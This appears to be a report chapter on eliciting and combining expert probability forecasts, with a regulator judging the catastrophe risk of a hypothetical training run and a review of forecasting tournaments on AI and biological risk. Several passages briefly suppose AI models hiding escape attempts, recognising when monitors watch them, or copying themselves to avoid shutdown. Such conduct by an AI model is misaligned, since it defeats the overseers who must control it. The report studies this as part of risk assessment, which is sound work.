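Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried the method on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of coral-eating starfish. They divided 76 people into eight groups and ran the whole exercise remotely in about five weeks. While discussing the starfish question, one person realised they had entered 60 instead of 0.6 (the measured figure was 0.14), and another realised they had misremembered where the reef was. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though specialists had checked them beforehand.

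Of the 76 people, 58 completed Round 2, and 45 of them changed at least one answer. The combined group answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both, although some people's revisions made individual answers worse. This is good evidence that the procedure works for quantities that scientists can measure within months, but weaker evidence that it works for rare catastrophes, where a mistaken belief might never be discovered.

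### FRI's survey on biological risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of how AI might affect the risk of biological weapons, with 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the others knew one of the two. The survey used conditional elicitation, in which people estimate a risk and then estimate it again under stated assumptions. Participants estimated the risk of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028, first as things stood and then under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do.

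The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', whose median rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. In the scenario where safeguards cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, the experts' answers imply that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. The safeguards included protections against misuse, screening of DNA and RNA orders, and keeping the weights of frontier models private, so somebody who stole the weights from Run A would undo part of the package.

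These are opinions about what would follow from a capability, not measurements, and most respondents were badly wrong about when AI would reach that capability. They expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

A forecaster who gave 1.5% on that condition should have moved towards 1.5% once it was met, unless other news lowered their estimate. Yet when FRI later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, the median was again 0.3%. This doesn't prove that anybody was inconsistent, because the groups and questions differed, but it is a good reason for the regulator to ask its panel again when a condition comes true instead of assuming that the earlier conditional answer applies.

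The Forecasting Research Institute asked this second group to estimate the risk of a major outbreak before and after they learned the results of the randomised trial of laboratory work mentioned earlier. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to AI to complete the main tasks. In the trial, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

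The forecasters disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

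## Combining the estimates into one probability

After the second private round, the five members of the Run A panel put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, but the regulator asked for one number. A pooling rule is a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one, and the common rules give very different results for these five forecasts.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result for Run A |
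|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the forecasts and divide by five | 5.3% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, then average the rest | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average the log odds and convert back | 1.4% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 1% |
| Extremised log odds | Multiply the average log odds by 1.5 and convert back | 0.18% |

The highest result is thirty times the lowest, although every row combines the same forecasts. The choice of rule matters much less for everyday forecasts. If two people say 30% and 80%, the mean is 55% and the geometric mean of odds is 57%. The rules give very different results when the forecasts are small and differ by factors of ten or more.

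### The arithmetic mean

The arithmetic mean of n forecasts is

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

The simple average of the forecasts is exactly right when each forecast is the true probability under a different hypothesis, one of the hypotheses is correct, and all are equally likely. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about Cambridge that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability is 55%.

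The regulator could be in a similar position. Suppose the panel members hold five different theories about what long reinforcement learning runs teach a model, and the regulator has no idea which is right. If the theory behind the 20% forecast has a one in five chance of being true, it adds four percentage points to the overall risk, however low the other forecasts are. A decision-maker who thinks any one of the forecasters may be right should therefore use the mean, giving more weight to any theories that are more plausible.

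The main weakness of the mean is that one person can determine the result. The 20% forecast accounts for three-quarters of the 5.3% mean, and if that forecaster had said 40%, the mean would be 9.3%.

The mean is also too high if the forecasters are estimating the same thing with errors. Suppose the evidence justifies 1%, and three people who read it say 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their mean is 3.7%, because the low forecast is only 0.9 percentage points below 1% while the high one is 9 points above it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how this asymmetry near the ends of the scale pushes an average towards 50%.

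### The median and the trimmed mean

The median avoids this problem. In the example of the three readers it is 1%, which is correct. For Run A it is also 1%, and it would be the same whether the highest forecaster had said 2% or 90%. This protects the result from typing mistakes, such as the misplaced decimal point in the Great Barrier Reef exercise, and from people who exaggerate to sway the group.

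But the median ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle. If the two most worried panelists both said 90%, two-fifths of the panel would expect a catastrophe and the median would still be 1%. The median is a sensible rule when most forecasters are probably about right and the outliers are probably mistaken, but a poor one when the outliers may have noticed something the others missed.

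To calculate a trimmed mean, the analyst puts the forecasts in order, drops the same number from each end and averages the rest. For Run A, dropping one from each end gives (0.5% + 1% + 5%) ÷ 3, or 2.2%. When the event is rare, dropping the highest forecast usually changes the mean more than dropping the lowest. The mean of all five forecasts for Run A is 5.3%. Dropping only the 0.1% forecast raises it to 6.6%, while dropping only the 20% forecast lowers it to 1.65%. Trimming both ends therefore lowers the estimate in almost any case where most forecasts are close to zero and a few are much higher.

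### The geometric mean of odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The geometric mean of odds is the probability p that satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (1/n) × [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))]

The log odds of the five forecasts are −6.91, −5.29, −4.60, −2.94 and −1.39. Their average is −4.23, which converts to odds of 0.0146 and a probability of 1.4%.

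Averaging log odds makes sense because they measure the strength of evidence. A new piece of evidence shifts a forecaster's log odds by the same amount wherever they started. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that if the forecasters all began with the same probability, averaging their log odds gives the belief of a hypothetical expert who received evidence of average strength. Tammet and colleagues prove that the rule is exactly right when two forecasters base their answers on the same evidence. It is also right when they have different evidence and both overstate it by doubling their log odds.

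Averaging log odds is also externally Bayesian, which means that updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same answer. Suppose the first checkpoint of Run A produces a test result that every forecaster considers four times as likely if the run will lead to a catastrophe as if it won't, so each multiplies their odds by four. The geometric mean of the updated forecasts is 5.5%, and updating the old figure of 1.4% directly also gives 5.5%. The order matters with the arithmetic mean, because the updated forecasts average 14.7% but updating the old mean of 5.3% gives 18.4%. Consistent updating is useful to a regulator that has to revise its estimate during a run.

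The mean becomes consistent if the forecasters' weights are updated too. Suppose the test result had an 80% chance of appearing if the run would lead to catastrophe and a 20% chance otherwise. The forecaster who said 20% then gave the result a 32% chance of appearing, whereas the one who said 0.1% gave it about 20%. Once it appears, the regulator should trust the first forecaster somewhat more than before. If it weights the updated forecasts in proportion to how strongly each person expected the result, the mean is 18.4% whether it averages before or after updating. The geometric mean of odds avoids this extra step only because its weights stay fixed, so forecasters gain no influence for having expected the evidence.

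The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to tiny forecasts. If the least worried panel member had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the result would fall from 1.4% to 0.37%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 5.3%. A single forecast of zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the others say. Analysts therefore set a minimum forecast, but the choice of minimum also affects the result. If that panel member had said zero, a minimum of one in a million would give 0.37% and a minimum of one in 10,000 would give 0.91%.

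When the panel estimates each kind of catastrophe separately, the geometric mean of odds can also give a different total depending on whether the analyst pools or adds first. Suppose one forecaster gives a cyberattack 1% and a pathogen 0.01%, and another reverses the figures. If the two catastrophes can't both happen, each forecaster's total is 1.01%. But the geometric mean of odds gives only about 0.1% for each catastrophe, so an analyst who pools the estimates before adding them gets about 0.2%. The arithmetic mean gives 1.01% in either order. An analyst who pools odds should have each forecaster state a total, and pool the totals.

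### Choosing between the mean and the odds

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who estimate a probability at 1% and 10%, and someone who can't tell which of them to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The right choice depends on why the experts disagree. If one has the right theory and the other the wrong one, the answer is 5.5%. If both are reading the same evidence, but one slightly overestimates its strength and the other slightly underestimates it, 3.2% is closer.

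The regulator can find out which is closer to the truth by asking the forecasters for their reasons, as the facilitator of the Run A panel did between rounds. If the 20% forecaster believes that reinforcement learning rewards hidden attempts to escape and the 0.1% forecaster doesn't, they disagree about theory. If both accept that it sometimes does but differ over how much an attack test on the cluster should reassure them, they disagree about the weight of the evidence. A panel will probably disagree about both, and then neither rule is exactly right.

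### Extremising

Extremising moves a pooled probability further from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log odds by a factor greater than one. For Run A, a factor of 1.5 changes the average log odds from −4.23 to −6.34, which converts to a probability of 0.18%.

The rationale is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Baron and colleagues imagine a group whose members all give an event a 60% chance, each based on different information. Someone who knew everything the group knew could be much more confident than 60%. The paper also suggests that forecasters deliberately hold back because they know they might be missing something. If this caution multiplies each person's log odds by some fraction c, the analyst can undo it by multiplying the pooled log odds by 1/c. For example, if everyone halves their log odds, the right factor is 2.

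How far to extremise depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, two forecasters started from 50%, and each gave an honest probability based on their own evidence. When they shared no evidence, the best factor was 2, so two forecasts of 80% combined to 94%. When they had the same evidence, the best factor was 1, which means no extremising. When each had one shared and one private observation, the best factor was 1.2, but no single factor removed the error, because the right correction depended on what the observations were.

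If the five forecasters had completely separate evidence, the corresponding factor would be 5, which would turn the Run A forecasts into a risk of about 1 in 1.5 billion. This number is not credible, because all five read the same file and heard each other's reasons.

### Extremising away from a base rate

Moving the average away from 50% makes sense only if the forecasters started at 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give tomorrow an average rain chance of 30%, they have seen signs of rain, so the correction should raise the 30%. Moving it away from 50% would instead push it towards zero, treating their evidence as evidence against rain. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* likewise recommends defining extremising as a move away from the base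 rate (how often such events usually happen). The best correction sometimes makes the average less extreme, as that paper's method did in 18% to 73% of cases across several public data sets.

With a base rate, the formula becomes

pooled log odds = base log odds + d × (average log odds − base log odds)

where d is the factor. Suppose forecasters would have given a typical large training run a 0.1% risk before they saw the file on Run A. The base log odds are −6.91. With d = 1.5, the pooled log odds are −6.91 + 1.5 × 2.68, or −2.88, and the risk is 5.3%. The same five forecasts and the same factor gave 0.18% when the starting point was 50%.

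Nobody has a reliable base rate for AI catastrophes, which is a serious obstacle to extremising. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) studies what an analyst can guarantee without knowing the forecasters' common starting point. It measures how much larger a rule's average squared error could be than the error of somebody who knew everything. With two forecasters, one of whom knows everything the other does and more, the difference can reach 0.0625 for simple averaging but is at most 0.0225 for the best rule. With many forecasters who each have separate evidence of the same quality, the worst case for even the best rule approaches 0.25, which the analyst could also guarantee by ignoring the forecasts and always answering 50%. An analyst who knows the starting point can work out the best answer from the forecasts.

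The result shows how much can depend on a number that a panel on AI risk would have to invent. It covers only worst cases, so it doesn't mean that pooling is usually useless.

A more practical danger is that extremising can make an underestimate of a small risk worse. The method is meant to recover information that some members of the group have and others lack, so it can't help when nobody has the information. If the whole panel has overlooked a route to catastrophe, every forecast is too low, and extremising away from 50% lowers the final estimate further. The members of the Run A panel have also shared most of what they know, so there is much less reason to use the method. The regulator should not extremise unless the forecasters worked separately and used clearly different evidence.

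### Cooke's classical model

All of these rules can give some forecasters more weight than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for setting weights by measured performance, which he calls the classical model. Before the experts answer the study's main questions, they answer about ten seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will know them before the study ends. For Run A, a seed question might ask how many of 200 simulated escape attempts an older monitoring program missed.

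For each seed question, the expert gives three values: one they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, into which the truth should fall 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst then counts how often it did. If s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares, p₁ to p₄ are the expected ones, and there are N seed questions, the distance between them is

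I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2 × N × I to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose one expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the ten true values. The distance is 0.044 and the calibration score is about 0.83. Another expert gives much narrower ranges, and the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten true values are outside this expert's ranges, which should have contained nine. The distance is 0.75 and the calibration score is about 0.002.

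The information score rewards narrow ranges. It measures how much more concentrated the expert's answers are than a spread-out background distribution that the analyst supplies. An expert's weight is

weight = calibration score × information score

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If the information scores are 1 for the first expert and 2 for the second, the second gets about 0.4% of the total weight even without a cut-off. Calibration dominates because it can vary by factors of thousands, while information scores usually differ much less. The analyst sets the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions, and then takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

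In 33 professional studies after 2006 that tested 320 experts this way, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis. Half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Asking the experts to identify these people would probably not have helped, because in the few studies where experts rated each other, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them did about as well as weighting them equally.

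Performance weighting had the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with three for equal weights and four for averaging the experts' stated values. This comparison is biased towards performance weighting because researchers used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. When they set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still beat equal weighting overall, although its calibration got worse. Practitioners of the classical model have produced almost all of this evidence, so independent tests would be welcome.

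The method works well for quantities inside a risk model, such as how often a monitor fails, but less well for the final probability for Run A. Ten seed questions can show that an expert's ranges are far too narrow, but not whether the expert's 0.1% should have been 1%. The seed questions must also resemble the question that matters, and nobody has seed questions about AI catastrophes. The cut-off could even exclude the only person who has spotted a new danger, if they did badly on questions about ordinary equipment.

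### What the tests of pooling rules found

Most of the evidence for extremising comes from forecasting tournaments on world politics. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used predictions by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their rule, which works with log odds and has one adjustable number, was more accurate than several widely used alternatives.

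Baron and colleagues used data from the same forecasting tournament, so the two studies are not independent evidence. In the tournament's first year, 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Baron and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. On 80 questions with two possible answers, extremising improved the mean forecast of self-described experts from 0.187 to 0.148, with a best factor of 2.43. For people who rated themselves as less expert, it improved the mean from 0.196 to 0.139, with a best factor of 3.08. After extremising, the less expert group's mean was more accurate than the experts', perhaps because its members had more varied information. The medians needed smaller factors, 1.78 for the experts and 2.34 for the less expert group,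 as expected if the limits of the probability scale cause part of the problem.

Baron and colleagues fitted these factors to the same questions they were scoring, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions. In later research they found groups whose best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) corrected each forecast for typical overconfidence or underconfidence and then averaged the log odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a simple average and gave a better answer on 86% of the problems.

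Sevilla, in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared rules for combining forecasts on 899 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The results below give recent forecasts more weight than old ones. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, and lower is again better.

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Extremised away from the 36% base rate | 0.106 | 0.340 |
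| Extremised log odds, factor 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Always answering 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The arithmetic mean performed worst of the pooling rules, and extremising away from the base rate performed best. Sevilla points out that the best result is slightly misleading, because he knew only afterwards that 36% of the questions had resolved as yes. He also chose the extremising factor of 1.55 because it fitted the data.

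He had been sceptical of extremising because analysts can pick whichever factor worked best in hindsight. He changed his mind because of a theoretical result by Neyman and Roughgarden, which gives a factor without any fitting. That factor approaches about 1.73 for large groups. Multiplying the average log odds for Run A by 1.55 gives a probability of 0.14%, and multiplying by 1.73 gives 0.07%. The regulator's limit of 0.1% lies between them. Both factors are reasonable given the research, so an official who could pick one after seeing the forecasts could decide whether Run A meets the limit.

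*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) makes a more limited argument. In its mathematical model, when forecasters differ in how much they know, moving the pooled forecast slightly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, is more likely to improve it than to harm it. This supports a small correction across a large set of questions, but Run A is a single question, where an error in one direction could do far more harm than an error in the other.

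### Why these tests say little about rare catastrophes

Hardly any of this research concerns events with a probability near 0.1% or 1%. More than a third of Sevilla's questions resolved yes, and the tournament questions concerned elections, resignations and other events that happen fairly often.

The scoring adds to the problem. Suppose the true risk is 1%. On average, a forecast of 5.3% adds about 0.0019 to the Brier score, and a forecast of 0.18% adds about 0.00007. Both are wrong by a factor of between five and six, but the penalty for the overestimate is about 27 times as large. A factor chosen to minimise the Brier score might therefore make estimates of small risks much too low without anybody noticing.

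Tammet and colleagues explain this in terms of decisions. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold at which someone might act, from 0% to 100%, so thresholds below 1% get only 1% of the weight. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. They also show that the choice of combining rule makes no difference at a threshold of exactly 50%, because for any two forecasts the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds are always on the same side of 50%. A test that counts only how often a combining rule correctly predicts yes or no can therefore miss large differences between the probabilities.

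In their computer simulations of a betting game, two forecasters had separate evidence, so the right rule was to multiply the odds. A bettor who averaged the forecasts instead had about 54% as much money after ten rounds as one who multiplied the odds. When exactly one of the two forecasts applied, multiplying the odds was the wrong rule, and a bettor who used it fell short of the right rule by almost as much. The researchers knew exactly how the evidence had arisen, but the regulator for Run A would have to guess.

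### A formula or an integrator's judgement

A formula uses only the forecasters' numbers, so it can miss information that would settle the question if they shared it. Suppose the cluster has one of two network designs, and the model has learned one of two attacks, each of which works against only one of the designs. A containment engineer knows the design, and a security specialist knows the attack. Each puts the chance of an escape at 50%. Together they could work out whether the attack will succeed, but no formula can determine that from two forecasts of 50%. Arieli and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that no rule can guarantee a better result than always answering 50% if the analyst assumes nothing about how the evidence is spread among the forecasters.

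An integrator, the named person who signs the final estimate, can bring the engineer and the specialist together and find out which forecasts depend on the same evidence. Suppose the three forecasters with the lowest estimates for Run A all relied on one attack test of the cluster. Averaging their log odds first, so that they count as a single source, raises the geometric mean of odds from 1.4% to 3.5%. If instead the two forecasters with the highest estimates relied on a single argument, counting them as one source lowers the mean from 1.4% to 0.9%.

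The same freedom lets an integrator reach almost any answer. Pressure from the developer for a low figure may sway the integrator, as may liking one forecaster more than another. Two careful integrators could read the same five explanations and report 0.5% and 4%, and it would be hard to show that either had made a mistake. A formula gives the same result whoever applies it. The tests of pooling rules compare formulas with each other, so they don't show whether an integrator would do better than a formula. The National Academies panel that reviewed the earthquake method thought judgement might be at least as valid as a formula, but it was not reporting an experiment.

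Combining a formula with the integrator's judgement seems best. The regulator fixes the formula before the first round, and the integrator publishes its result. The integrator may then adjust that result, but has to explain each adjustment and give its size, such as "raised from 1.4% to 3.5% because three forecasts relied on one test". A reviewer who disagrees with an adjustment can remove it and see the resulting probability.

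For Run A, the geometric mean of odds without extremising is a reasonable default. The panel members have read the same file, which is close to the situation where the rule is exactly right, and they will have to update on the same checkpoint results. But if their reasons show that they mainly disagree about theory, the arithmetic mean is the better choice. The regulator should publish the arithmetic mean in either case.

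### What to publish beside the number

A regulator that sees only "1.4%" can't tell whether five people all said about 1.4% or gave answers ranging from 0.1% to 20%. The panel should publish every forecast, without names if its members want anonymity. For a large panel, the lowest and highest forecasts and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would be enough.

It should also publish the result under each of the other rules the regulator listed beforehand. The list has to specify how many forecasts the trimmed mean drops, what minimum replaces a forecast of zero, and any extremising factor and base rate. Otherwise somebody who dislikes the result can search for a rule that gives one they prefer.

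Dissenters need more than a line in a table. The person who said 20% should explain in their own words which route to catastrophe they have in mind, which evidence persuades them, and what result would change their mind. The same applies to the person who said 0.1%, since a very low forecast can also have a large effect on the pool. A published summary for Run A might read:

> The final estimate is 1.4%, the geometric mean of the odds from five forecasts (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%). The regulator chose this rule before the first round. The other rules it listed give 5.3% (mean), 2.2% (trimmed mean) and 1% (median). The integrator made no adjustment. One forecaster dissents at 20% because the attack test did not cover a model that can recognise when it is being monitored. That forecaster would go below 5% if the test were repeated with such a model and found no way out.

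The range from 0.1% to 20% shows how much five people disagree. It is not a confidence interval, and the true risk could be outside it if all five have made the same mistake.

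## How far forecasters can be trusted on AI catastrophe

The five forecasts for Run A ranged from 0.1% to 20%, and the regulator has to decide how much to rely on them. It can't check the panel's record on AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. But researchers have asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions, had the two groups debate their answers, and scored the predictions whose outcomes are now known.

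### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her results include answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two counts are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

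Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. FRI gave prizes for good written reasons. The median forecasts of disasters caused by AI were:

| Disaster caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
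| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of the lesser disaster by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2030 is 35 times as high. The question about Run A ends in 2029, so it falls in the period where the two groups are furthest apart in relative terms. The regulator's limit of 0.1% is between their two figures for 2030, although those figures are for a disaster far larger than 10,000 deaths and cover all AI systems instead of one run.

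The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the danger from AI and least about nuclear war. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the gap probably reflects people's general outlook, regardless of what they know about AI.

Four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, knowing that no result would soon embarrass them. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

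Tournament participants who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* recalled hastily written notes, slow feedback, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One wanted video calls because comment threads were a poor way to explore such complicated disagreements. Other commenters pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The experts in the tournament may therefore be more worried about AI than AI experts in general.

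The answer format can matter even more. In FRI's public survey, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this. The regulator could ask each member of the Run A panel for both a percentage and odds, and query any answers that don't match.

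### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by 2025. Four of them were about how well AI would do on difficult tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how both groups underestimated its performance. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

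| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But all four were caused by unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

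The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so these rules were hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, though there was only weak evidence that the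 median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

Forecasts about AI have since been more accurate, at least over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others had thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores. This error matters for the Run A panel because hacking is the skill it most needs to predict.

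In the tournament, the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about catastrophe as the less accurate ones, which is the comparison of most interest to the regulator. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

### Where the two groups disagree

In April and May 2023, FRI held a more intensive debate among 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

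In a Forecasting Research Institute study, two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical, estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not why their estimates changed. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

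Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap.

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (the sceptics put the chance at 90%, the concerned group at 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly such harm would come,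 how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group starts from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

A review of one argument shows where the estimates differ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, each assuming the ones before it. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment reported superforecasters' estimates for the same steps.

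| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant AI systems | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This leaves humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5% |
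| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Multiplied together, those steps have a 42% chance on their figures and 21% on his. For the last three, their figures give 0.5% and his give 25%. (All six of the superforecasters' figures multiply to about 0.2%, lower than their overall 1%, because a group's typical answers to separate steps don't have to multiply to its typical total.)

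Carlsmith, whose employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the review, did not move his estimate far towards those of the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight to give their forecasts on questions so far in the future.

Benchmark results are mainly evidence about the first step, so the tournament's AI questions tested that part of the argument. Superforecasters don't have to be especially optimistic about that step to reach a low total probability. They could have been right about every benchmark and wrong about whether people would contain the damage, or the reverse.

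### Current estimates and their definitions

FRI now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by that year and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates are 1% by that year and 10% by 2100.

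*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, with figures that look far more alarming. In late 2025, researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies added no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. It fell to about 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

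| Study | Group | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts, median | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.35% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts, median | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) to 1% (rapid) |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts, median | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
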